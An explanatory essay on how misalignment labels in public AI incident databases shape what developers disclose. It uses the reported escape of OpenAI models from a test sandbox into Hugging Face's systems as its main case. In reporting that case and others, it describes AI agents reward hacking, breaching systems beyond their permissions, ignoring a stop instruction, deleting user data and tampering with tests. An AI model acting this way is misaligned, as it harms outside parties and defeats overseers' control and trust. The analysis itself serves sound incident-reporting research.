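# How misalignment labels in public AI incident databases affect what gets reported

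## How AI incident databases label causes, shown on one case

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm or came close to causing it. Examples include a robotaxi driving into a flooded road, a lawyer filing a brief citing cases a chatbot made up, and a fraudster phoning a mother in her daughter's cloned voice. Public AI incident databases collect such events so that engineers, regulators and journalists can learn from them, much as aviation authorities collect reports of near-collisions. Some databases include near misses, while others record only harm that has already happened.

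Some databases also label the cause of an incident, such as a criminal, a careless user, a software fault or misalignment. Misalignment means, roughly, that the system was working towards something the people responsible for it did not want.

People who write about incident reporting disagree about how a misalignment label affects what gets reported. Some expect developers to disclose less if their incidents might be given such an alarming label. Others think the label is needed to distinguish real misalignment from ordinary software faults. Critics of AI hype worry that describing machines as having their own goals exaggerates the technology's power and shifts responsibility away from the company behind it. Few of these writers discuss misalignment labels specifically. Most of the evidence is about incident reporting in general, so applying it to misalignment requires further inference.

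### Misalignment, goal-directed behaviour and malfunction

Misalignment is behaviour directed at something other than what the developer, the deployer or the user intended. Goal-directed behaviour is a series of actions best explained by an outcome the system was working towards. This definition does not imply that the system is conscious. A chess program that gives up its queen to force mate five moves later is both goal-directed and aligned. A malfunction is a failure to perform as designed because of limited capability, a bug or poor robustness (a tendency to fail when conditions change).

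A coding agent, a program in which a language model works through many steps with little supervision, might delete a folder because it misread a file path, which is a malfunction. It might also delete tests that its own code keeps failing, leaving a final report that shows no failures. This second deletion counts as misalignment because it served an outcome that nobody had asked for. The user sees missing files in both cases. Telling them apart requires the logs, and often the model's written reasoning as well, but outsiders rarely have either.

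The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, makes much the same distinction. Its *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* contrasts ordinary errors with strategic, deceptive or harmful actions that help a model satisfy its goals, and cautions that such actions do not show malice in the models now on the market. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* puts misaligned AI in a separate category from misuse, in which people use AI to break laws or violate democratic values. In misuse, the unwanted goal belongs to a person. Scheming is a narrower term than misalignment and covers only the covert pursuit of misaligned goals.

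A labeller underclaims by recording an incident as less goal-directed or less serious than the evidence supports, and overclaims by recording it as more so.

### Where the entries come from and who labels them

The Responsible AI Collaborative maintains the AI Incident Database (AIID), which is modeled on the public register that gives each known software vulnerability its own number. The database defines an incident as any alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment that involves an AI system (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024, *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*). Its entries draw on other people's reporting, mainly press articles and public statements. Anyone can submit a report, and human editors curate the entries.

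The AI Incident Database held a little over 750 incidents in 2024, and its numbering had reached 1697 by late September 2026. That growth is a poor measure of how often AI causes harm, because the database reflects what its editors had time to look for. Atherton (2026) explains in *AI Incident Roundup* that the 148 incidents added between May and July 2026 include a cluster from Kosovo because reports of AI-made videos around the country's election prompted him to work backwards through the local press.

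Outside contributors supply the cause labels in the AI Incident Database (AIID). The database hosts three taxonomies, or sets of defined categories, and according to its *List of taxonomies*, the people and organisations who contribute a taxonomy are responsible for it. The first, from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, classifies harms, not causes. The second, the Goals, Methods, and Failures taxonomy, includes causes, but only technical ones such as skewed training data, and annotators can mark each as "known" or "potential". In 2024 it covered 188 incidents, about a quarter of the collection. The third comes from the MIT AI Risk Repository. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) found in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* that none of the three covers the full database. They attribute the use of several taxonomies to the database founder's assumption that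 reasonable people may classify the same incident differently.

The MIT AI Incident Tracker is built on AIID's collection. Arcola AI built and runs a language-model pipeline that labels the raw reports, and people spot-check the output and correct the tool when it makes mistakes. MIT describes the pipeline's agreement with expert consensus as comparable to the agreement between two independent experts, and warns that some labels will still be wrong. Overall agreement is a weak measure of accuracy on rare categories, because the pipeline could match experts on hundreds of deepfake scams and mislabel every misalignment case with little effect on its overall score.

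The third database, the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM), belongs to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries. It draws on news reports and needs no submissions. The OECD said the first version scanned 150,000 news sources worldwide. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes the process used since November 2024. Software retrieves events with AI-related tags from a news aggregator called Event Registry. A small OpenAI model, GPT-4o mini, filters out events that look irrelevant. A larger one, GPT-4o, uses the aggregator's summaries to sort the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. Each entry shows a short rationale tagged "AI generated" and a notice that the text does not represent the OECD's official views. An OpenAI model therefore helps determine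 how the monitor classifies news about OpenAI. This is an odd arrangement for a public record, though nothing suggests that it has skewed an entry.

Developers take no part in choosing the label in any of the three. AIID accepts company responses, and its editors list a company's own statements among the reports on an incident. The MIT pipeline uses those reports and the OECD's models use news summaries, so they receive a developer's account indirectly. That account can still strongly influence the label, because when only the developer has the logs, its first public statement may be the only description of the cause available.

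### MIT's fields and the shortage of misalignment cases

MIT's labels originally sorted risks that researchers had described in the literature, and people only later applied them to events. Sidhu and colleagues list the mismatch between forward-looking risk categories and records of real incidents as one of the field's open problems, and this mismatch is visible in the labels' definitions.

The entity field names the main cause as AI, human or other. According to the AI Incident Database, "AI" means that the risk arises from the system's own decisions or actions, such as generating harmful content. "Human" covers causes such as a poor choice of training data, malicious design and improper use. The intent field records whether the outcome was expected or unexpected "from pursuing a goal", but the definition does not specify whose goal. If a model games a test by breaking a rule, the outcome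 is expected given the model's goal but unexpected given the developer's, so a careful labeller could choose either label.

Besides these causal fields, there are seven risk domains. Domain 7 covers the safety, failures and limitations of AI systems. Its two most relevant subdomains here are 7.1, "AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values", and 7.3, "Lack of capability or robustness". Subdomain 7.3 includes systems that fail to perform reliably under varying conditions, which is close to malfunction as defined above.

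The definition of 7.1 includes less dramatic behaviour than its title, which might suggest only an AI system pursuing its own goals. It covers reward hacking, in which a system earns its reward by a route its designers did not intend, and goal misgeneralisation, in which a system learns a goal in training that diverges from the intended one in new conditions. Under the definition, humans may introduce these behaviours during design and development, so a 7.1 label is compatible with holding the developer responsible.

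AIID shows MIT labels for 988 incidents. Of these, 261 are in domain 7, and 253 of those are in subdomain 7.3. That leaves at most 8 for 7.1, the misalignment subdomain, and the three others, which cover dangerous capabilities, lack of transparency, and AI welfare. Misalignment therefore accounts for at most 0.8 per cent of the labelled incidents, and quite possibly less.

The causal fields give a very different impression if read carelessly. The entity is AI in 699 incidents, human in 281 and other in 8, and the intent is intentional in 416. Even if all 289 human and other cases were intentional, the remaining 127 intentional incidents would have to be labelled "AI". A journalist in a hurry could therefore report at least 127 cases of AI systems causing harm on purpose. Since 7.1 holds at most 8 incidents, nearly all of these must be something else. They are probably cases such as deepfake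 fraud, in which a person deliberately uses the system to generate harmful content. MIT's summary of the tracker supports that guess, since it gives deepfake video generation as the most common purpose of the systems involved.

AIID does not date its labels for the 988 incidents, but they look old. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) reports that the tracker counted 1,366 distinct incidents in March 2026. For September, *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026) gives 44,940 severity ratings at 30 per incident, or 1,498 incidents. The batch on AIID is about two thirds of that current total. If the labelling followed the order of the collection, it stopped after the 750 incidents of 2024 and well before March 2026, most likely in 2025. AIID's copy of the taxonomy also lists 23 subdomains where Sidhu and colleagues count 24, which is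 another sign of an earlier version.

The batch's age could well explain part of the shortage. Few people were then running agents that act for hours or days on real systems, so the batch would contain few incidents involving them. At least 510 incidents have been added since. In its written summary of the newer data, MIT highlights fraud and deepfakes but gives no figure for 7.1.

Age may not be the only reason. Only 22 of the 988 incidents are pre-deployment, meaning that they happened before end users had the product. Developers test their models hardest at that stage and are best placed to catch them misbehaving, but press reports, the database's main source, seldom cover what happens inside a company then. The domain totals are also consistent with each incident getting only one domain, so a misaligned agent that leaks personal data may be filed under privacy and never appear in domain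 7. And the classifier may have mistaken misalignment for incompetence in some of the 253 cases in 7.3. The counts cannot separate these explanations, or rule out the simplest one, that misalignment had not yet caused much public harm. The count of 8 shows only how seldom this classifier used the label on this batch.

### One event under several labels

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well some of its models could attack software. The models left their test environment and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to find the answers to the test. Within six weeks, public accounts had variously described the incident as an attack by a criminal, a security failure, a malfunction, a loss of control and misalignment.

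Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, was the first public account of the incident. It describes an intrusion by an autonomous agent system and refers throughout to "the attacker". The company did not yet know which model was behind the agents, and it had called in law enforcement. Anyone labelling the cause that day would reasonably have filed the event under malicious actors, because on the available evidence it looked like someone had deliberately used an AI tool to attack the company.

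Five days later OpenAI (2026) announced that the agents were its own. The company published the statement under the heading of security, called the event an "unprecedented cyber incident", and described the models as "hyperfocused" on solving the test. It mentioned alignment once, towards the end, in a list of things to strengthen. OpenAI's explanation that the models were "hyperfocused" implies that their behaviour was goal-directed but leaves open whether anything was wrong with the goal.

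AIID opened its entry, *Incident 1604*, the next day, 22 July, according to an early editor's note (AI Incident Database, 2026). The heading says that OpenAI models "reportedly compromised" Hugging Face's infrastructure during a cybersecurity evaluation, and the description says they operated "beyond the sandbox's intended network boundaries". (A sandbox is a sealed-off computing environment for tests.) The named editor, Daniel Atherton, claims almost nothing about the cause, and the entry shows no cause label. It sets out the order of the disclosures and lists twelve reports, three of which are statements by the two companies. OpenAI appears both as the developer and, with Hugging Face, as a harmed party.

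In his summer roundup, Atherton placed the incident in a group of eleven titled "Agentic systems, cybersecurity, and operational misuse". The same group contains a ransomware operator who reportedly used a language model, and an agent that reportedly tried to delete its user's emails after she told it to stop. The groups work as broad editorial themes, which is how Atherton offers them, but they would be useless as causes, since this one puts deliberate misuse by a person together with disobedience by an agent.

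Because of this restraint, a researcher who filters AIID by cause to find misalignment cases will miss Incident 1604. A text search may still find it, because one of the OpenAI statements in the entry has "misaligned models" in its title, but most incidents have no such statement.

The OECD's monitor has several entries for the same event, and their rationales describe the cause differently. The rationale in *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* gives the cause as the AI system's "malfunction during testing". In *OpenAI AI Agent Escapes Containment, Hacks Hugging Face in Multi-Day Breach*, it is "malfunction and unauthorized use", and in *OpenAI AI Models Escape Testing Environment, Breach Hugging Face and Other Platforms*, it is "malfunction or misuse". The last entry also identifies the system differently, as ChatGPT.

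The OECD added two more entries in late August. *Autonomous AI Models Escape Testing, Attack Hugging Face, Prompting US Investigation* (2026) combines the event with cases from Meta and Anthropic, and describes systems acting beyond their intended constraints. *OpenAI's Codex Persistent Mode Causes Security Incident at Hugging Face* (2026) attributes the event to a new mode of OpenAI's coding product, which does not match the company's account of a cybersecurity evaluation. Anyone who treated each database entry as a separate event would count this one up to five times, with a different cause nearly every time.

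The OECD defines an AI incident as harm that follows from the "development, use or malfunction" of an AI system. A language model that has to justify an entry against that definition will naturally use one of those three nouns, which do not include misalignment, so it would be wrong to read "malfunction" here as a considered finding. "Unauthorized use" and "misuse" seem to have the same origin. The monitor's structured fields cover principles, industries, stakeholders, harm types and the system's task, but not the cause, so causes appear only incidentally in the free text.

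The word "misalignment" does sometimes appear in that free text. In its rationale for a July entry, *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026), the same OECD monitor cites "malfunction and misalignment" in how the system interpreted instructions and permissions. The monitor thus applied the stronger term to an agent that deleted too much but not to agents that broke into another company, for no apparent principled reason.

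The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a US think tank, used a different kind of label. Its report *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (6 August 2026) rates the event Level 2 on a loss-of-control scale that runs from Level 0, normal operation, to Level 5, a fundamental compromise of the mechanisms that keep a system in check. IST gave the same rating to two other sets of incidents from the same weeks. Level 2 requires that the behaviour has moved from a test environment into a production environment and that several observations point to the same warning sign, which here was the unauthorised acquisition of resources. IST also saw goal misgeneralisation in the Hugging Face case, citing OpenAI's own word, "hyperfocused".

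A Level 2 rating measures how far an incident went, but is not much evidence of why it happened. IST thinks the agents were intent on finishing the task at hand, or on appearing to finish it, and were not pursuing any broader goal. It also notes that in all the incidents some safety classifiers were off, nobody was monitoring in real time, and some path to the internet existed, all of which are human decisions. IST also asks for the exact prompts, because without them outsiders cannot easily tell whether an incident came from the model's own behaviour or from badly specified instructions.

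That caution matters for another case in the IST analysis. Anthropic's Claude models got into the systems of three outside organisations during tests. According to the prompts, the environment was simulated and had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection live. Anthropic described the incident as a misunderstanding between itself and its evaluation partners. In one run, however, Claude noted in its reasoning that the action would be a real attack if the internet was real, then concluded that the setting was staged and went ahead. "Human error" and "misaligned behaviour" each describe part of what happened, so a form that allows only one cause would leave out the other.

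OpenAI settled on misalignment as its explanation in late August. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, published on 26 August 2026, says that the models' actions were misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks. It names four patterns behind those actions: reward hacking, persistence on tasks that seemed impossible, unauthorised communication between agents, and agents taking over goals from one another. OpenAI's technical report of the same day classed the incident as "misaligned behavior in an outlier scenario" and blamed a rare combination of circumstances. A later account, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, says that the company first understood the event mainly as a security issue and then came to see that models "resorting to misaligned strategies" on hard tasks had driven it.

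OpenAI accepts the serious label "misaligned behavior", but its use of "outlier scenario" implies that readers should not expect the behaviour again soon. Elsewhere in the same report, OpenAI describes reward hacking as a long-standing problem present in all current frontier language models, which makes the behaviour sound less exceptional than the setting in which it went unchecked.

The computer scientist Cal Newport disputed that any agent had gone "rogue". He argued that systems in this kind of test are meant to get around restrictions and hack into servers, and that the real issue was OpenAI's sloppiness. He is right that the company switched off safeguards and then failed to watch closely enough. His claim that the models did what they were meant to do is weaker. According to OpenAI, the test was meant to measure whether a model could find and exploit a flaw in the software it had been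 given. Taking the answers from someone else's servers defeats that purpose, so it meets the definition of misalignment even though OpenAI was careless.

"Malfunction" is the least fitting of these labels for the models, because nothing about the intrusion suggests that they lacked capability. It fits the test environment better, since that was supposed to contain the models and did not.

The case would not have had one obvious label under MIT's fields either. The entity could be AI, because the agents took the actions, or human, because people decided to run the test with so few protections. Intent depends on whose goal the labeller has in mind. An internal test is pre-deployment by MIT's definition, but GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, was already available to customers. Subdomain 7.1 best fits the evidence available in late August, because its definition names reward hacking. On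 the evidence available on 16 July, a classifier would have been justified in choosing cyberattacks, a subdomain of malicious use. If a machine assigned the label in the first week and nobody revisited it, the database would keep the early understanding long after the company had dropped it.

The choice of word has started to have practical consequences. On 5 September OpenAI acknowledged a separate episode, not previously made public, in which its agents had written to outside websites. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), it promised a framework for reporting misaligned model behaviour. Eleven days later it made six more disclosures under a new internal process, which Fried and Sabin (2026) covered for Axios in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*. The article's headline used the term "safety incidents", while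 the title in the page's code used "misalignment incidents". Under a framework of that kind, an event that staff file as a bug or a security problem may never be considered for disclosure as misalignment. Whether the law required a report of the July event is a separate question that depends on the law's own definitions.

A security label leads people to examine networks and passwords, a misalignment label leads them to examine how the company trains its models, and Newport's "sloppiness" leads them to examine its managers. Each label makes the incident a different department's problem, and some of these problems are far more embarrassing or expensive than others, so a database's choice of label can benefit some people and hurt others.

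## The case that misalignment labels deter disclosure

A misalignment label usually hurts the developer most, and often only the developer has the logs that would justify it. The developer can then avoid the label by not disclosing the event. Nobody has measured how often developers do this, and the argument that they do starts from what lawyers and database builders know about incident records in general.

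### Why companies avoid records of harm

In 2018, when Sean McGregor began the work that became AIID, he expected companies and governments to build their own incident collections and share them. Eight years later, they mostly had not. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, McGregor (2026) blames tort law, the civil law under which people sue over injuries. A plaintiff who wants damages has to establish a harm, and a collection of AI incidents is a record of harms. During discovery, when each side in an American lawsuit can demand relevant documents from the other, a plaintiff's lawyer could ask for the whole collection. Frank, detailed accounts of what went wrong and why would be the most useful entries for both engineers and the plaintiff.

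McGregor thinks the danger is growing. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, while about two thousand other lawsuits were pending its result. He reads the verdict as a sign that courts may come to treat AI systems as products that can be defective. In *Inside the Incident, Episode 5* (2026), he and Andrew Burt also showed how easily a database entry can lead to a legal claim. They played a game called "Find the Tort", in which they named the legal theories that might apply to real AIID entries.

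Companies still need to know what their systems get wrong. According to McGregor, many of them collect "incident analogues", such as user complaints and bug reports, which serve some of the same purposes without calling anything a harm or an incident. If a coding agent deletes the tests its own code keeps failing, the problem could be logged in a bug tracker as "test files missing after agent run" and the ticket closed by the next day. A lawyer could still obtain that ticket, since discovery covers relevant documents whatever their titles, but would have to find it among thousands and then persuade a jury that it describes something dangerous. A file headed "incidents" would make this easier, and one headed "misalignment incidents" would presumably help more, though McGregor does not discuss the word "misalignment".

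He advises companies to have in-house lawyers turn incidents into engineering requirements without adding to the company's liability. This is sensible advice for a company, but the public may learn very little, because the lesson and the account of what happened can both stay inside the firm. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI agents, says that insurers and their customers sometimes prefer lawyers to safety engineers when they want to limit liability, and that companies then bury forensic findings to avoid creating evidence of negligence. It cites evidence of this from cyber insurance and says there is no reason for AI to be different. A cause label depends most on forensic findings, because they explain how a failure happened.

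McGregor's advice to governments comes closest to the subject of labels. He wants them to begin with AI security incidents and to label the data explicitly as security data, because "names have power". Governments have coordinated reports of software vulnerabilities for decades, and most people accept that everyone benefits. Collecting data that could increase powerful companies' liabilities is politically much harder. He is concerned with what governments can realistically collect and with friction between security and safety specialists. He does not claim that companies would disclose more if a form were labeled "security".

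If the word "security" makes records easier to obtain than "harm" does, it is reasonable to expect "misalignment" to make them harder to obtain, because that word makes it harder to blame an outsider. The security heading on OpenAI's first statement about the Hugging Face break-in is only weak evidence for this, since the company may have chosen the word that matched its understanding at the time.

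Other writers report the same fears in less detail. *Incorporating AI Incident Reporting into Telecommunications Law and Policy* (2025), a study of India, lists damage to reputation and legal reprisals among the barriers to reporting. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) includes unresolved liability questions among the things that discourage full reports. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a US think tank, warned in Legal.io's *Calls Grow For A Federal AI Incident Database* that mandatory reporting could expose companies to litigation if someone later uses the data against them. None of these sources counts the reports that companies withheld because of these fears or mentions misalignment labels.

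### What the label could add to a lawsuit

How much a developer should fear the label depends on how a plaintiff could use it. One of the two main routes to damages is negligence, under which a developer pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. The other is strict liability, under which a developer may have to pay even if it took all due care, according to an explainer in Lawfare.

A plaintiff in a negligence case usually has to show that the harm was foreseeable. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025), a report for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, lists this among the obstacles to suing over AI agents, because a long chain of developers, deployers and users makes it hard to establish who could have foreseen what. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) describes a response from other legal scholars, who argue that alignment failures are foreseeable as a class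 even though nobody can predict the particular thing an agent will do. Yao accepts that this argument helps to establish a duty of care but doubts that it settles how to divide the fault.

A misalignment label classifies an event as a foreseeable kind of failure. The label cannot show what the developer knew beforehand, so it does little to help victims of that event sue, but it could do more to help victims of a later, similar one. A developer whose agents broke out of a test in July would struggle to describe a similar escape in October as a surprise. When the developer decides whether to disclose the July event, it therefore has to consider possible lawsuits over later ones.

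Even so, the label may add little evidence on this point, because developers seem to have stopped contesting that harm was foreseeable. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan (2026) found no case in which an AI developer had argued in its defence that its model's misaligned behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent. The developers all argued that they had taken reasonable precautions. He thinks a company that claimed to be helpless would risk punitive damages, which courts award on top of compensation to punish especially bad conduct.

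A developer that investigates its own risks and writes down the results can cite its diligence in court, but Ramakrishnan points out that the same records may help to prove that the product caused the injury and that the company knew of the risk. That knowledge can expose the company to punitive damages. An internal note from March that classes an agent's behaviour as misalignment would be awkward evidence in a lawsuit over the same behaviour in June. A label that an outside editor added to a public database in March would be much weaker evidence. It would show that the company could have read about the problem, but the company could answer that the editor had never seen the logs.

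The label might also support a claim of defective design. Lawyers distinguish a flaw in one item, such as a cracked bottle, from a flaw in a whole product line. Calling an agent's behaviour misaligned suggests that training gave the model a tendency towards that behaviour, which every copy would share and which other customers with similar injuries would want to know about. This is an inference from general product law, and there are no reports yet of a court treating a database's cause label this way.

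How much blame falls on the user also matters, because American rules on shared fault have sharp thresholds. Haykel explains that in four states and the District of Columbia a plaintiff who is one per cent at fault recovers nothing, and that 33 states bar recovery once the plaintiff's share reaches 50 or 51 per cent. The report's examples include Operator, an OpenAI agent that spent $31.43 on eggs without the permission of the *Washington Post* reporter using it. He had logged the agent into his grocery account, which gave it access to his payment details. Haykel treats this as an error, not misalignment. But in a similar case with a larger bill, a small shift of blame from the user to the agent could decide whether the developer paid anything, so the developer would have a reason to prefer an explanation that left room for a user's mistake.

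The label helps a plaintiff much less in strict product liability. The plaintiff has to show that a defective product caused the injury, but not what the developer intended or whether the model had anything like an intention. If an agent wipes a customer's database, the customer's loss is the same whatever the agent was working towards. Yao notes that a California law, AB 316, also bars a defendant from using an AI system's autonomy as a standalone defence. Yao would have courts read the log of the interaction to work out where an agent departed from its authorised task, and the log is far better evidence of that than a one-word label.

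Strict liability does not solve the problem, however. American courts have not settled whether software counts as a product. Ramakrishnan adds that product liability would not cover models that cause harm after escaping a developer's internal testing environment. The Hugging Face break-in was that kind of event, so a lawsuit over it would probably be about negligence, and evidence of what OpenAI knew would matter a great deal. Strict liability could even encourage secrecy. If proof that a model caused the harm is enough to make its developer pay, the developer has more reason not to produce that proof, and evidence that it knew of the danger would still increase what it owes through punitive damages.

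Ramakrishnan also proposes a change to negligence law that would make the choice of label hardly matter. If a model did something that would be a serious crime or an intentional wrong if a person did it, the plaintiff's case could go to the jury without further evidence of carelessness. He calls such behaviour a "malfunction", but his examples of misaligned behaviour include theft and blackmail on a model's own initiative. A company that had persuaded a database to record such a theft as a malfunction would gain nothing from that label in a court that adopted his proposal.

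A public misalignment label is more likely to hurt a developer before a lawsuit reaches discovery, by attracting journalists, worried customers and lawyers who might bring a case. In discovery, the plaintiff can get the developer's logs and internal messages, and has little use for a category assigned from press reports. The developer's own written diagnosis is a greater legal risk than the database's label.

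### The disclosure decision in numbers

A simple model shows when these costs would change a company's decision. Let C be the cost of publicity, L the added cost of a misalignment label and q the chance that a database applies it. B is the credit that the company earns for candour. If the company stays silent, p is the chance that the event comes out anyway, and K is the penalty for having concealed it, including lost trust as well as fines. A company that cares only about its own costs discloses if

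C + qL − B < p(C + qL + K).

The left side is the expected cost of disclosing. The right side is the expected cost of silence, which the company pays only if someone exposes the event. Solving for p gives the chance of exposure above which disclosure pays:

p > (C + qL − B) / (C + qL + K).

With invented values of C = 5, L = 4, B = 2 and K = 10, in any unit of money, the threshold is 3/15, or 0.20, when there is no misalignment label and q is zero. It rises to about 0.29 with an even chance of the label, and to 7/19, or about 0.37, if the label is certain.

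A company that puts the chance of exposure at 0.30 would disclose without the label, because disclosure costs 3 and silence has an expected cost of 4.5. With the label, it would keep quiet, because disclosure costs 7 and silence has an expected cost of 5.7. A company with a 0.10 chance of exposure hides the event with or without the label, and one with a 0.60 chance discloses either way. In this version of the model, the label changes behaviour only when the chance of exposure is between 0.20 and 0.37.

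The band moves if the other costs change. Each row below keeps C = 5 and L = 4.

| Invented case | Threshold without the label | Threshold with a certain label |
|---|---|---|
| K = 10, B = 2 | 0.20 | 0.37 |
| No penalty for concealment (K = 0, B = 2) | 0.60 | 0.78 |
| Heavy penalty for concealment (K = 40, B = 2) | 0.07 | 0.14 |
| More credit for candour (K = 10, B = 4) | 0.07 | 0.26 |

To cancel the label's effect and bring the threshold back to 0.20, the penalty K would have to rise from 10 to 26, or the credit B from 2 to 5.2. Neither looks easy. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, note that California's SB 53, which requires large AI companies to report on risks, caps financial penalties at $1 million. That is little to a frontier developer, so most of K has to come from lost trust or from the courts. Ramakrishnan suggests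 that legislatures could increase K by making a developer pay extra damages if it lost a lawsuit over an incident it had failed to discover and disclose. He doubts this would fully offset the incentive to stay ignorant, so he also favours direct regulation.

B is more disputed. In the Legal.io article, supporters of a federal incident database reply to Thierer that a company taking part in shared safety monitoring can show reasonable care if a dispute arises. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) go further in *Catastrophic Liability*, arguing that thorough documentation reduces liability for responsible developers. They cite research on nuclear security in which judges, attorneys and insurers confirmed that good governance records can significantly reduce a company's exposure. But those records show how carefully a company manages its risks. It is much less obvious that a jury would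 give a company credit for an incident report, which shows an occasion when its risk management failed.

The chance of exposure depends mostly on whether the event affected anyone outside the company. In the Hugging Face case, the victim went public before OpenAI did, so silence would have been a poor choice with or without a label. Outside investigators can also find traces that a developer has missed or withheld. *Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026) describes how the research organisation Transluce used public records to move the earliest known activity of this kind from May to March 2026, and possibly back to November 2025.

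When an event stays on a developer's own machines, the organisation that operates the agent also controls the record, the labels and the timing, as Lemieux and Abouzeid put it. An agent that tampers with its own test results leaves no victim to complain, so p may be close to zero. The company would then stay silent whatever the label, at least if it acts on the narrow self-interest assumed in the model. The label should therefore matter most for events in between, such as those that a few employees or a testing partner know about and might reveal.

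### How outsiders read silence

The formula assumes that silence carries no penalty until someone exposes the event, but two economics papers from 1981 give reason to doubt that. Sanford Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* and Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* showed that buyers can treat a seller's silence as bad news. If a seller could prove at no cost that its product was good but does not, buyers conclude that it is not good.

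Suppose five AI developers had 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 serious incidents last year, and each can prove its own number. If they all stay silent, the public assumes each had the average, which is 2. The developer with none therefore gains by publishing its record. The average for the others is then 2.5, so the developers with one and two incidents also gain by publishing. The developer with three then publishes to avoid being confused with the one that had four. Only the developer with four is still silent, and the public can work out its number from that silence.

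If that reasoning held for AI incidents, a label could not do much to deter disclosure. Suppose a company that stays silent loses 3 in trust even if the incident stays secret, with the other invented numbers unchanged. Without a label, disclosure is then the better choice at any chance of exposure above zero. If a label is certain, disclosure is the better choice when the chance of exposure is above 0.25, compared with 0.37 when secret incidents carried no loss.

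*Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Ronald Dye, 1985) explains that silence often reveals much less because outsiders may not know whether a silent company has any information to disclose. In the example with five possible records, if half of all developers monitored their systems too thinly to know their own numbers, and the public could not tell which half, the public would estimate that a silent developer had about 2.4 incidents. A developer that knew it had three or four would do better by staying silent, because people might think it did not know its number.

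AI developers fit Dye's account fairly well, because a developer that reports nothing may really have seen nothing. According to Lemieux and Abouzeid, OpenAI's monitors had covered 20 per cent of the samples in the runs behind two incidents it reported. Anthropic's first scan of its evaluations missed one of four incidents. Ignorance of why an agent acted as it did is even easier to believe, since finding out may take weeks of reading logs. The public can reasonably expect a company to know that its agent deleted a database, but it is less reasonable to expect an immediate explanation of why the agent did so. Outsiders are therefore less able to punish silence about the cause than silence about the event.

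### Withholding the cause instead of the event

The timing of labels supports the same conclusion. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes the route into a public database as a series of filters. Someone has to detect the harm, recognise it as an AI failure, record it and report it before the database can pick it up and check that it is within scope. The database assigns a cause label only after all of this, when the event is already public. The label can still influence earlier steps if a company anticipates it. But a misalignment label needs evidence of what the model was working towards, so it is easier for the company to announce the event and leave that evidence out than to hide the whole event.

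The result changes substantially if a company can also make a bare announcement, with no logs and no account of the AI model's reasoning. Suppose this reduces the chance of a misalignment label to 0.1 and earns a credit for candour of only 1. The expected loss is then 5 + 0.4 − 1 = 4.4. For the company with a 0.30 chance of exposure, this is the smallest loss available, since a full account has an expected loss of 7 and silence 5.7. Without any misalignment label, it would have given the full account, with an expected loss of 3.

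In this version, the label causes complete silence only when the chance of exposure is between 0.20 and about 0.23. Above that range, it leads companies to give thin accounts instead of full ones. If the bare announcement earned the whole credit of 2, the threshold for speaking would fall to about 0.18, lower than with no label at all. Companies would then have a reason to describe the event in their own words before a victim or a journalist did. The numbers are still invented, and they leave out the risk that the missing details come out later. The result depends mainly on the assumption that labellers will not infer misalignment from a thin account. That seems likely where editors or classifiers work from press reports and company statements.

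This weakens the claim that misalignment labels stop companies from reporting incidents, but the labels may still discourage candid explanations, as the cyber insurance precedent suggests. A developer could announce that an agent "exceeded its permissions" without disclosing the reasoning in which the agent decided to do so. The event would enter the database, probably as a security problem or a malfunction, and researchers counting misalignment cases would miss it without knowing.

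Some developers do not avoid the word "misalignment". OpenAI adopted it for the Hugging Face incident within six weeks, and Lemieux and Abouzeid call it "the developer's word" because it keeps attention on the model and away from the other organisations whose controls failed. For a company that promotes itself on its alignment research, L might be small, or a frank account might earn enough credit to offset it. But the break-in was already public when OpenAI used the term, so its choice is weak evidence of how a company would handle an event that nobody else had noticed.

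Misalignment labels could also deter companies from investigating, before they have anything to disclose. Ramakrishnan worries that liability discourages companies from investigating their risks as well as from reporting them, and he lists misaligned systems that evade human control among the dangers that society relies on developers to understand. Diagnosing misalignment takes deliberate work, and a company that fears the answer can fix the fault without diagnosing it. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* reports that many developers either never store the data an investigation would need or soon delete it. Without that data, a company can truthfully say that it does not know why its agent acted as it did.

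## The case that misalignment labels prevent underclaiming

If databases dropped the misalignment label to keep developers sharing information, agents would still do things nobody had asked for, and editors would have to file those incidents under another label, most likely malfunction or cybersecurity. Supporters of a separate label expect this to produce underclaiming, because each case would look like another bug or break-in and nobody would ask the developer why its model behaved as it did.

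The total number of malfunction reports can hide a trend. Suppose a database receives 100 malfunction reports in January, and 5 of them concern agents that worked around an explicit prohibition. By June there are 25 such reports, but better software has cut ordinary faults from 95 to 75, so the total is still 100. Anyone who reads only the totals sees no change, although reports of agents working around prohibitions have increased fivefold.

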